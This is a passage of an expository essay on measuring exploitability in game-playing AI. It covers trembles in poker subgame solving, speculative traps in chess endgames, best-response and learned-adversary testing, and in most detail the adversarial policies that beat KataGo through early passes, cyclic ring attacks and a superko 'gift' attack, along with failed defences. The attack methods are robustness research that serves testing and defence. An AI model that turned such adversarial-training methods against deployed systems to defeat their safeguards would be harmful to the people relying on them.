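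Kubíček and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by requiring trembles only in the opponent's decision about whether to enter the auxiliary game that a poker program solves in the middle of a hand. They call the refined solution a gadget game sequential equilibrium. Each option's minimum probability is $\varepsilon$ times a prior estimate of its likelihood, which they suggest taking from the program's rough strategy for the whole game. They prove that for every ordinary equilibrium of the auxiliary game, there is a refined one that does at least as well in every situation from which the opponent might enter.

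In their matching-pennies example, the rough strategy forfeits half its rounds and can guarantee only −0.5 per round. The game value is 0.5, so the strategy's exploitability is 1. Once the trembles have ruled out forfeiting, the program chooses only between heads and tails. Any mixture of the two guarantees at least 0, so exploitability falls to 0.5 or less. It need not fall to zero, because the opponent still prefers to stop and the program therefore has no incentive to mix the two evenly.

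Kubíček and colleagues ran their experiments on Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel, a card game of secret bids. For each game they prepared 25 rough strategies from different stages of training and 20 random ones, then re-solved part of the game with and without the trembles. The trembles did not increase exploitability and often reduced it, though by more than 50% only in the best cases.

They also give an example in which trembles can't help. Suppose the rough strategy for rock-paper-scissors always picks rock. The auxiliary game is meant to keep the new strategy safe by requiring it to do no worse than the old one against any choice the opponent may have made. Only rock wins every time against scissors, so always picking rock is the only solution, and its exploitability remains 1.

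### Traps that cost nothing

Trembles improve the policy, while Jansen's thesis considers whether the other player could make better use of its freedom to choose among equal moves. Against a fallible opponent, he argues, a player should choose the move that the opponent is most likely to follow with a mistake, which he calls speculative play. When the moves really are equal, this carries no risk, and it improves results on average as long as the player's predictions are better than a coin toss. It can't help a perfect player who opens on the Nim board, because only one move there is correct.

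A player may also make a slightly inferior move to set a better trap. Jansen analyses this with a simple model in which each side always has one correct move and one mistake to choose from. Let $e$ be the probability that the player wrongly predicts whether the opponent will err. If the opponent errs half the time, the sacrifice pays on average only when

$$\frac{\text{cost of the opponent's mistake}}{\text{cost of the sacrifice}}>\frac{1}{1-2e}$$

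If one prediction in four is wrong, the opponent must lose more than twice as much from the mistake as the player gives up in the sacrifice. The required ratio grows without limit as the error rate $e$ approaches one half.

Jansen tested the idea in the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen wins with best play, but the win can take 31 moves and is difficult for people. His programs played the losing side, using a complete table of the distance to the win from every position. Two reference programs always chose a move that delayed the win the longest. One broke ties at random, and the other chose the move after which the smallest share of replies were optimal. The speculative programs could choose a move that allowed a win a few moves sooner if they predicted that a person would then make a mistake. They based these predictions on common habits, such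 as giving check whenever possible.

Seven people, from club players to an International Master, and one chess program played 43 games for the thesis. The traps worked in the first series, where the players lost an average of 0.99 moves of progress per turn against the reference program and 1.36 against the speculative one. But the speculative program had also given up progress to set them, and after subtracting that, the players' net loss was 0.94, slightly less than against the reference program. In the second series, a revised version raised the players' losses from 0.95 to 1.28, or 0.99 net. With five players in each series, the small net differences could easily be chance. A more cautious version that never gave up more than one move at a time did better against two of the three people who faced it, though they played only a few games.

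Haworth's *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* examines the safer form of the idea, in which the player chooses only among equally good moves. It discusses two games in which BELLE, Ken Thompson's chess program, defended the same endgame against the grandmaster Walter Browne. Browne began both games 31 moves from a win. He failed to win the first within the 50 moves that the rules allow, and won the second on the fiftieth move. BELLE had the full table of distances and apparently chose at random among equally long defences.

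Haworth models a fallible winner as someone who moves to a position at distance $a$ from the win with probability proportional to $a^{-c}$, where $c$ measures skill. With $c=0$ the player moves at random, and play approaches perfection as $c$ grows. Given a choice between positions at distances 10 and 20, a player with $c=1$ chooses the shorter route two times in three, and one with $c=5$ chooses it 32 times in 33. Haworth treats Browne as roughly a player with $c=20$. In the second game, BELLE had a choice of equal moves four times and only once picked the one that was hardest for such a player. The best choices would have gained about 0.3 of a move, and since Browne had no moves to spare, Haworth thinks they might have earned a second draw.

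He is more doubtful about sacrifices. In a position that Jansen had used to illustrate them, giving up one move of delay helps only against players with $c$ below 2.5, far weaker than Browne. Even among moves that delay the loss equally long, the best trap can depend on the opponent. At one point in the second game, one rook move was the better defence against players with $c$ below 6.3 and another was better against stronger players, so BELLE needed some estimate of Browne's strength to choose correctly.

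## What does it show when an adversary built to beat the policy finds nothing?

Unlike a perfect player, an adversary built to beat a policy looks for that policy's weaknesses. If it can't win, either the policy has no weakness that an opponent can exploit, or the adversary wasn't good enough to find one. The game results look the same in both cases, so to judge which is more likely, a tester needs to know how the adversary searches and how well it does against policies whose weaknesses are already known.

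### Solving the game for one player

Once a policy stops changing, it makes each move in a given position with a fixed probability. Its opponent therefore faces a single-player problem, and the solution to that problem is the best response to the policy.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* gives a procedure for finding a best response to the tested policy by working backwards from the ends of the game. A finished game is worth its payoff. Where the tested policy or chance moves next, the procedure averages the values of the next positions, weighted by probability. Where the opponent moves next, it takes the value that is best for the opponent and records the move. When it reaches the start, the recorded moves form a complete best response. If cards are hidden, the opponent must make the same move in all the positions it can't tell apart, so it picks the move with the best average value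 over them.

This takes much less computation than solving the game for both players. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out that a single backward pass is enough when one side is fixed, whereas equilibrium solvers such as the CFR family need many iterations. But the pass still has to cover the whole game. Timbers and colleagues call exact computation feasible for limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed and there are roughly $10^{14}$ decision points. It is out of reach for no-limit hold'em, which has about $10^{160}$, and for Go, which has about $10^{170}$.

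Researchers can now compute exact exploitability for larger games. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) released programs that do this for five games, including a version of Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. These games have 6 million to 27 million information states (an information state is everything a player knows when it has to choose). Earlier papers had reported exact figures only for games with up to about 25,000. The programs take less than two minutes on ordinary hardware, so the team could measure the results of 7,000 training runs.

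Programs that search during play are harder to measure because nobody has written down their complete policy. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) builds that policy for small games by running the search at every decision point and merging the results into one strategy. In its tests, one search technique that is supposed to be safe seemed to make the strongest starting strategies slightly more exploitable. This was probably because the search stopped before converging and errors accumulated from one stage to the next. An approximate adversary could easily miss a change this small.

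### Any adversary gives a lower bound

In larger games, testers have to make do with an opponent $\sigma$ that is weaker than the best response $b(\pi)$. By definition, no opponent can hold the tested policy to a lower score than the best response does, so

$$v-u(\pi,\sigma)\;\leq\;v-u(\pi,b(\pi))=\varepsilon(\pi)$$

The left side is what the adversary won beyond the game value, and the policy's exploitability is at least that much. This holds however the adversary chose its moves, even if it studied the policy's probabilities closely, as long as the moves were legal and it didn't see hidden cards. Testers estimate the left side from a limited number of games, so the bound has a margin of error.

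A tester therefore learns much more from a high figure than from a low one. *Reinforcement Learning* trained adversaries against frozen policies for the fighting game *Street Fighter*. Against one policy, the adversaries won 96% of the time from one side of the screen and 91% from the other, so even an ideal adversary could add only 4 and 9 percentage points. If an adversary wins nothing, the lower bound on exploitability is zero, which the tester already knew because exploitability is never negative.

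Testers can raise the bound by training several adversaries and keeping the best result. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which studies systems with thousands of interacting agents, trains three different kinds of adversary against the same policy and reports the highest gain. If the scores are noisy, the highest will tend to be slightly too high, so the top-scoring adversary should play a fresh set of games before anyone relies on its score.

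### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a poker adversary that takes little computation. It needs no training, but it needs access to the tested program's probabilities.

At the start of a hand, the adversary treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by how often the program would have acted that way with that pair, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. It then values each of its own options as if no more betting would follow. If it bets, it assumes the program will either fold at once or call, and that both sides will then check until the end.

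Let $P$ be the chips in the pot, $c$ the amount the adversary must add to call, and $a$ the extra amount it is considering betting. Let $f$ be the probability that the program folds to this bet, and $w$ the adversary's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The bet is worth

$$U(a)=fP+(1-f)\big[w(P+a)-(1-w)(c+a)\big]$$

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, nobody has bet in this round, and the adversary would win 60% of the time if both sides checked to the end. Checking is therefore worth 6 chips. If the adversary bets 10, the program folds 30% of the time and calls otherwise, and the adversary wins half the hands when the program calls. The bet is worth $3+0.7\times(10-5)=6.5$ chips, so the adversary bets.

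The weakness of this method shows up against a program that always calls. Such a program never folds, so when there is nothing to call the formula reduces to $wP+(2w-1)a$. Whenever the adversary's chance of winning is even slightly above one half, a bigger bet raises the estimated value, so it bets all its chips. A true best response waits until all the cards are out, then bets everything on the better half of its hands and wins three quarters of those bets. With 200 big blinds per player, it wins an average of about 50 big blinds per hand, or 5,000 per hundred hands. Local best response won 3,400 per hundred hands when it could bet throughout the hand, and 4,900 when Lisý and Bowling forced it to check or call in the first two of the four betting rounds.

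The same thing happened against real poker programs. The table gives the adversary's winnings in big blinds per hundred hands. Slumbot and Act1 finished second and third in the 2016 computer poker competition. Hyperborean is an earlier competitor from the University of Alberta, and the last row is for a program that Lisý and Bowling discuss separately.

| Tested program | Fold or call only | 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only |
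|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 105 | 62 | 506 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 72 | 57 | 468 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 52 | 76 | 376 |
| Act1 2016 | 41 | 243 | 330 |
| "Full cards" program | −42 | 161 | 240 |

Against both versions of Hyperborean, an adversary that could only fold or call won more than one with 56 bet sizes to choose from. The difference is clear for the 2013 version and only just outside the margin of error for the 2014 one. Extra options can't hurt a true best response, since it can leave them unused. But local best response compares betting now with never betting again, which leaves out the value of waiting for another card and betting then. Each extra bet size gives it another chance to commit its chips too early, or to make the program fold when it would have lost more later. When the test forbids early bets, the adversary has to wait, and it usually does much better.

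Even this crude method found large weaknesses. Folding every hand loses 75 big blinds per hundred hands, and each of the four competition programs lost more than four times that against it. These weaknesses did not show in the competition, where Slumbot lost to the winner by only about 1.2 big blinds per hundred hands.

The "full cards" poker program is the best example of how a test that finds no weakness can mislead. Most poker programs of the time saved memory by treating similar hands as the same, but this one distinguished every hand and instead limited the bet sizes it planned for. When local best response could use only those bet sizes, it lost 54 big blinds per hundred hands, although a full best response with the same sizes would have won 9. When local best response used other bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 240.

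Local best response also failed to beat DeepStack, a program that recomputes its strategy as each hand unfolds. DeepStack beat a group of professional players by 49 big blinds per hundred hands over almost 45,000 hands. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that local best response lost to it by more than 35 big blinds per hundred hands under a variety of settings. They say that either finding DeepStack's weaknesses takes a deeper search, or it is substantially less exploitable than earlier programs. Local best response beat each of those earlier programs by over 300, so DeepStack probably lacks the faults they had in common. It could still have faults that only show up over several bets, which local best response isn't built to find because it looks one action ahead.

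### A learned adversary with a deeper search

Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker rule of thumb with a neural network so that the method would work in other games. Their version, called approximate best response, has a training loop similar to AlphaZero's, except that the opponent is always the policy being tested.

Before each move, the adversary computes the probability of each hidden hand the policy might hold, as local best response does. It draws one of these hands at random and simulates a line of play. In the simulation, it searches as AlphaZero does on its own turns and uses the tested policy to choose actions on the policy's turns. After many simulations (800 in the poker experiments), the adversary chooses its move according to how often it tried each one.

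A tested policy that runs its own search may be slow to respond. In Go, the adversary therefore planned using only the policy's network, but played its games against the full program. The lower bound still holds because it depends only on the results of those games.

Timbers and colleagues checked both methods in limit hold'em against simple policies whose exploitability they already knew. Against a policy that always calls, local best response recovered 99.1% of the known exploitability and the learned method only 69%. Against a policy that picks legal actions at random, local best response recovered 64.6% and the learned method 98.9%. Local best response assumes that its opponent will call until the end, as the first policy does. Betting early also does little harm in limit hold'em, because a small fixed bet doesn't use up the chips for later ones. Exploiting the random policy takes planning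 over several moves, which local best response doesn't do.

These percentages depend on the implementation as well as the method. In the version published in 2022, the learned adversary recovered 97% against always-call and 90% against random play. These two policies are so simple that they were the same in both versions, so the adversary must have changed. The network can also introduce error. In Leduc poker, an adversary that stored its estimates in a table recovered over 99% against random play, while one that used a network recovered 86%.

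For stronger opponents in large games, there is usually no known value to check against. Slumbot allows a partial check because both methods have played against it. The learned adversary won 126 big blinds per hundred hands from a close reproduction of the 2016 program. This was more than the local method won when it could bet in every round, but less than a third of the 402 it won when it could bet only in the last two rounds, and only the pot or all its chips. If Lisý and Bowling had never tried that restriction, 126 might have seemed like a good estimate.

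An adversary that finds weaknesses in small games may still miss them in large ones. Rudolph and colleagues object to small benchmark games because success there means learning a precise policy for a handful of situations that keep coming up, while a player in a large game has to cope with vast numbers of situations it has never visited. They are writing about training policies, but an adversary has the same problem when it has to learn where a policy is weak.

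### When the adversary never wins

The clearest case of an uninformative failure comes from chess. In 2020, Timbers and colleagues trained an AlphaZero-type chess program and set their adversary against versions saved at different stages of its training. The adversary learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 batches of training data but found nothing to exploit in those saved after 100,000 or more.

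The program was still weak. With search, it could beat level 5 of Stockfish, a leading chess engine with adjustable strength, but no higher level. Its network alone couldn't beat level 0. A full-strength engine would presumably have beaten it easily without studying it.

Timbers and colleagues think the adversary failed because it never won. If every game ends in a loss, no move looks better than any other, and the network learns only to predict a loss everywhere. The search can't help much, because it relies on the same predictions. If a beginner adversary wins or draws once in a million games, it has about a 10% chance of getting even one such result to learn from in 100,000 training games.

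The difficulty grows with the strength of the tested policy, so the method is most likely to fail without any sign on the policies that testers most want to check. In chess, the adversary had trouble even against a player who moved at random, drawing about a tenth of its games.

Timbers and colleagues suggested starting the adversary with a network that had already learned from the tested program's games against itself. In the 2022 version they used a different remedy for Go. Their two AlphaZero-type programs normally made 800 visits, or search steps, before each move. An adversary trained directly against them won about 20% of its games against one and 40% against the other. They then started the adversary against a version that made one visit per move, and raised the number to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 as it learned. Trained this way, it won about 90% of its games against the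 same full-strength programs.

This also casts some doubt on the comparison between the two programs. The program that lost 20% of its games to the first adversary had won only 23% of its games against the other program. Timbers and colleagues take this as evidence that the program that wins in direct play can be more exploitable. But staged training raised the adversary's win rate to around 90%, so the gap between the 20% and 40% loss rates may mostly reflect how hard each program was to learn from.

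In the 2020 Go experiments, the adversary had won without this help. It played until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed, which ends the game. The AlphaZero-type program predicted a win for itself, but the computer's scoring rules counted stones that human players would have removed as dead. Such boards had apparently come up only early in its training. More visits made the weakness harder to find but didn't remove it, and later attacks on the Go program KataGo were similarly successful.

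An adversary that wins less and less as the policy trains is easier to interpret than one that never wins, though some doubt remains. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained adversaries against saved versions of Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In the three-player game, the adversary's average reward fell from about 1.0 per round against an early version to about 0.25 against much later ones. A network with hidden layers four times as large did no better, so Dewey and colleagues conclude that network size wasn't limiting the adversary. However, both networks learned by the same method, and an adversary trained by a different method might still win more, so they describe their figures as a lower bound.

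Each new version of the policy also needs a new adversary. In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2023) point out that a small change in one player's strategy can cause a large jump in the best response to it. In their example, one player chooses a number $x$, the other chooses $y$, and the first receives $xy$. Suppose both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, and the tested policy plays $x=0.1$. The best response is $y=-1$, and the policy loses 0.1. If retraining shifts the policy to $x=-0.1$, the best response becomes $y=1$. The old adversary, still playing −1, now loses 0.1 per round, so the policy appears repaired although it is as exploitable as before.

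### What a run of clean games establishes

Suppose a finished adversary plays $n$ games against the policy and wins none. If its true chance of winning each game is $p$, and the games are independent, it will fail every time with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that still gives such a run at least a 5% chance satisfies

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 games without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 cases without seeing a particular complication.

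That rate applies only to the same opponent and the same starting positions. In the four-region game, 3,000 games without a win for a perfect player would put the perfect player's chance of winning below one in a thousand, although a best response would win every time. A low failure rate is also easy to get against weak opponents. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a program for the board game Stratego that beat five older programs almost every time, but treats that benchmark as only a sanity check.

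The games must also be independent. Two programs that never vary their moves repeat the same game from a given start, so $n$ is 1. Games played while the adversary is still learning don't count towards $n$, because they come from a series of different opponents. Under the rule, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million games without a failure, so some testers use importance sampling to steer their tests towards likely failures.

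The same arithmetic applies to training runs, where a tester wants to know whether another adversary trained in the same way would succeed. Timbers and colleagues show three separate runs against their chess program, with similar results. The approximation $3/n$ is useless for so few runs, but the exact formula gives $1-0.05^{1/3}\approx 0.63$. Three independent failures are therefore compatible with a chance as high as 63% that the next run would find a way to win. Bringing that limit below 10% would take 29 failed runs, and each of their large experiments in 2020 used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day.

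## Why do adversaries trained against Go programs keep finding the same weakness?

Gleave and colleagues' crumpled blocker won by disrupting the runner's behavior, not by blocking well. But the simulated robots in that study fell short of human performance, so a much stronger policy might not have had the same problem. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on David Wu's KataGo, which was then the strongest Go program that anyone could download. Their adversaries beat it, and later adversaries beat versions that had trained against the earlier attacks. Most of these adversaries won in much the same way, by capturing a large ring of stones.

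In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players call a group dead if it can't escape capture, even while its stones are still on the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row.

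### Training against a frozen copy

The adversary trains by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's would teach it to play like KataGo. It can use KataGo's network to evaluate any position but can't read the network's weights.

The method closely resembles approximate best response, the learned adversary that Timbers and colleagues used in Go. Both plan as if the tested program chose moves directly from its network, without search. A more accurate version also simulates KataGo's search, and the computation the adversary needs then grows in proportion to the number of visits KataGo makes per move.

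Wang and colleagues started their adversary from random weights, partly to encourage it to explore instead of becoming a better ordinary player. A random player loses every game to KataGo, and the same problem caused Timbers and colleagues' adversary to fail in chess. But networks trained with KataGo's code also learn to predict details such as who will own each point of the board, so an adversary can learn something even from a lost game. Wang and colleagues also started the adversary against an early version of KataGo and moved it on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a set threshold. Once it could beat the latest version, they increased KataGo's visits too.

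A high win rate alone wouldn't show that the adversary had found a specific weakness, because a stronger Go program would also beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much compute the adversary's training used and looked for non-transitivity, a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a third player, and that player beats the adversary.

### From early passes to rings of stones

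The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100, a data-centre chip, or about 0.1% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. As in Timbers and colleagues' 2020 experiments, the games were scored under Tromp-Taylor rules, which leave dead stones on the board. An empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it. KataGo's network passed while the adversary's stones were still there, and the adversary then passed too. It won because the empty area around its stones did not count for KataGo.

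Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a rule that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay in territory it couldn't lose. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The rule had little effect on KataGo's ordinary strength, since the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one at 2,048 visits per move.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure against the patched program, using 2,223 GPU-days of compute, and got an adversary with an entirely different strategy, called the cyclic attack. The adversary leads KataGo into building a long chain of stones that closes into a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones. Meanwhile, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside and fills the ring's liberties. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring.

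KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before it loses the ring. More search helps, but the adversary still won most games. It won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search and 95.7% at 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched program, it won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, with 50 games at each setting, so the true win rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

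### Beating KataGo while losing to amateurs

Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. A person beats the cyclic attack by capturing the small group inside the ring, which leaves the adversary with dozens of wasted moves.

An adversary this weak would finish near the bottom of an ordinary tournament, and nobody looking for a strong opponent for KataGo would choose it. Strong players have good reason to avoid its moves, because a sensible defence refutes them. The attack doesn't depend on reading far ahead, since giving the adversary more than 600 visits per move did not help.

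People can also learn the attack. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the Go server KGS. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

A match in July 2026 illustrates how odd this is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, but with a two-stone handicap in his favor. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he had studied the program for months, and many experts had thought even one win would be a success. In the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided fighting. The two sets of games used different versions of KataGo under different conditions, so the handicaps aren't directly comparable. Still, a match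 like Shin's measures how well KataGo plays the positions that arise in normal good play, and its advantage in those positions has little to do with how it handles a ring.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without any retraining, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that beat top professionals. Those rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs and should win almost no games against programs this strong. People using the attack have also beaten both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

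The details of an attack may still depend on the version it trained against. The final cyclic adversary also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but it did badly against a much earlier one. An adversary that beat that early version did badly against the later ones. Outside Go, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) ran 432 learned attackers, each with different training settings, against six defended policies. Settings that worked well against one defence often failed against the others, which is another reason to train new adversaries for each policy.

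### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They added more positions as online players found new kinds of ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo, playing without search, was winning 94.1% of its games against the original cyclic adversary, according to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*.

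Wang and colleagues then trained the old adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the newer KataGo. The adversary's win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more: repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of neural network. Newly trained adversaries beat all three defences.

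| Tested program | Adversary's starting point | What it learned | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Random weights | Early pass | No search | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The same, passing restricted | Random weights | Cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic adversary | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
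| KataGo, December 2023 | Early checkpoint | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic adversary | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic adversary | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Previous round's adversary | Cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Early checkpoint | Cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic adversary | Cyclic | 512 | 91% | 9% |
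| Vision transformer | Cyclic adversary | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute column matters because anyone can reach a 50% win rate by training an equally good copy of the program with as much compute as its makers used. An adversary that wins with much less compute points to a specific weakness. Tseng and colleagues count all the compute used to train an adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from. They also use a more generous estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues, who put the second adversary's compute at 14% of KataGo's.

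One of their three criteria for judging a program's robustness is how much compute an attacker needs to beat it. Another is how quickly the program overcomes an attack when given more search. The third is whether it is "human-robust", meaning that there is no point in a game at which an ordinarily skilled person, taking over without hindsight, would consistently do much better. None of the programs in the table meets this standard, since an amateur can answer these attacks almost every time.

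#### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary that found a new weakness. Because they wanted variety, they started it from a copy of the cyclic adversary saved before that adversary had learned to attack rings. After further training, it won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits. They estimate that 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

In this attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. The superko rule forbids that capture because it would recreate an earlier board position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo loses the game.

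Wu explained the mistake in a comment on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*. Similar shapes are fairly common in ordinary games, where the order of moves makes them harmless. The exact form of the superko rule rarely matters, and when Wu changed it in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. His best guess is that the network has generalised too far from the harmless cases. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

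#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training that adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself. Each round of defence ended when KataGo's win rate stopped rising, and each round of attack ended when the adversary was winning most games at a chosen number of visits or had used up its budget.

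KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it could still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But every new adversary found another version of the cyclic attack. The last one won 59% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The defence also seems to have made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play, since the 2022 version it started from beat the final one in 66% of games at 4,096 visits each.

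The nine rounds did make some attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary from the early checkpoint that had led to the gift attack, without training it against any of the intermediate versions of KataGo. This adversary also learned a cyclic attack, and won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

#### A different kind of network

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all used convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods of the board to larger areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which any part of the board can directly influence any other. They estimate that the program reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

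An adversary adapted to this transformer program beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. So convolution can't be the whole explanation. The attack took a lot of compute relative to the program's training, though, because the program had received little training. Most of the 467% in the table went into training the original adversary. Adapting it took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the program.

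Tseng and colleagues think the more likely cause is self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may learn a way of judging groups that works for nearly every shape those copies make. Wu gives a similar account in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview published in March 2026. Players have a rule of thumb for telling a real eye from a false one by looking at the points around it. The rule can fail when a group forms a ring, because two eyes that look false can sometimes keep the group alive. People also get this wrong at first, but they usually understand it after an explanation. These shapes are so rare in self-play that the network judges them by what it learned from ordinary groups.

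### Why the weaknesses appear one at a time

An adversary earns its reward by winning, and finding a second way to win earns nothing extra. Suppose it knows two exploits that win a share $p_1$ and $p_2$ of games, and uses the first in a share $q$ of them. Its overall win rate is

$$qp_1+(1-q)p_2$$

If $p_1$ is larger than $p_2$, the win rate is highest when $q=1$, so training pushes the adversary to use the first exploit every time. If the two exploits work equally well, training doesn't reward the adversary for keeping both.

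An adversary that already wins a share $w$ of its games can raise its win rate by at most $1-w$. The first adversary won 99.9% of the time, so learning the cyclic attack could have added at most 0.1 percentage points. After the patch cut its win rate to zero, it could gain up to 100 points. The second adversary also beat the unpatched program, so the weakness to cyclic attacks existed before the patch. Region C of the four-region game was hidden in the same way until engineers repaired region B.

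Training the adversary against a version of KataGo that used more visits per move might also have exposed it, because the early-pass trick would have won less often and the adversary would have had more to gain from another strategy. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the trick won only 15% of games, though the more accurate version of the adversary's search raised this to 88%.

In his comment, Wu describes the same behaviour within the class of cyclic attacks. He expects any particular adversary to find one or two flaws more or less arbitrarily and then concentrate on them, leaving many others undiscovered. One of the project's adversaries relied on a single KataGo setting that affects passing, and changing that setting defeated it. The web page *Iterated adversarial training* notes that training with the other setting would probably have produced a different adversary.

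Testers can also save money on compute by staying close to an attack they already know. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 version. Tseng and colleagues report that adapting it took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the program it beat. The gift adversary needed about 1,700 GPU-days after its early checkpoint. Adapting an old adversary takes little compute and can show that a repair failed, but it also makes testers much more likely to find another version of the old attack.

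An adversary can get stuck before it finds a reliable exploit. In rounds five, six and eight of repeated training, the adversaries did rather poorly against the versions of KataGo they trained against, but the final adversary later beat all of those versions, even at high visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had become stuck in local minima, which are strategies that small changes can't improve even though a very different strategy would do better. If the experiment had ended after round eight, its adversary's poor result would have looked like evidence that the defence was working.

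### Is the ring simply the biggest weakness?

Adversaries may keep attacking rings because nothing else works as well. Considerable evidence supports this. The cyclic attack still works against heavy search, whereas the gift attack becomes less effective, and it beats programs that different teams built with different kinds of network. It also reappeared after nine rounds of training KataGo against it, in an adversary that had started from a checkpoint with no cyclic attack. If KataGo had many other weaknesses that were equally easy to exploit, that adversary would probably have found one of them.

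However, the number of cyclic results in the table overstates how often adversaries found the weakness independently. Six of the ten adversaries started from one that already attacked rings, and all six still did after training. Of the other four, which had to find their own exploit, two learned the cyclic attack, one the early pass and one the gift. Even these four aren't fully independent, because the early checkpoint came from the training run that later produced the first cyclic adversary. There are too few runs to tell how often a completely fresh start would lead to attacks on rings.

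The answer also depends on what counts as the same weakness. A person sees one idea in all these attacks and can use the same defence against them. Wu points out that the positions can differ in the size of the ring, the number and size of its eyes, whether the group inside is alive, and how many liberties every group has, among other things. These features can combine in an enormous number of ways. KataGo learned to handle the combinations it had trained on but still failed on others that a Go player would consider almost identical, so each adversary may have found a weakness that was new for the network.

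I think both explanations are partly right, and the experiments can't say how much each contributes.

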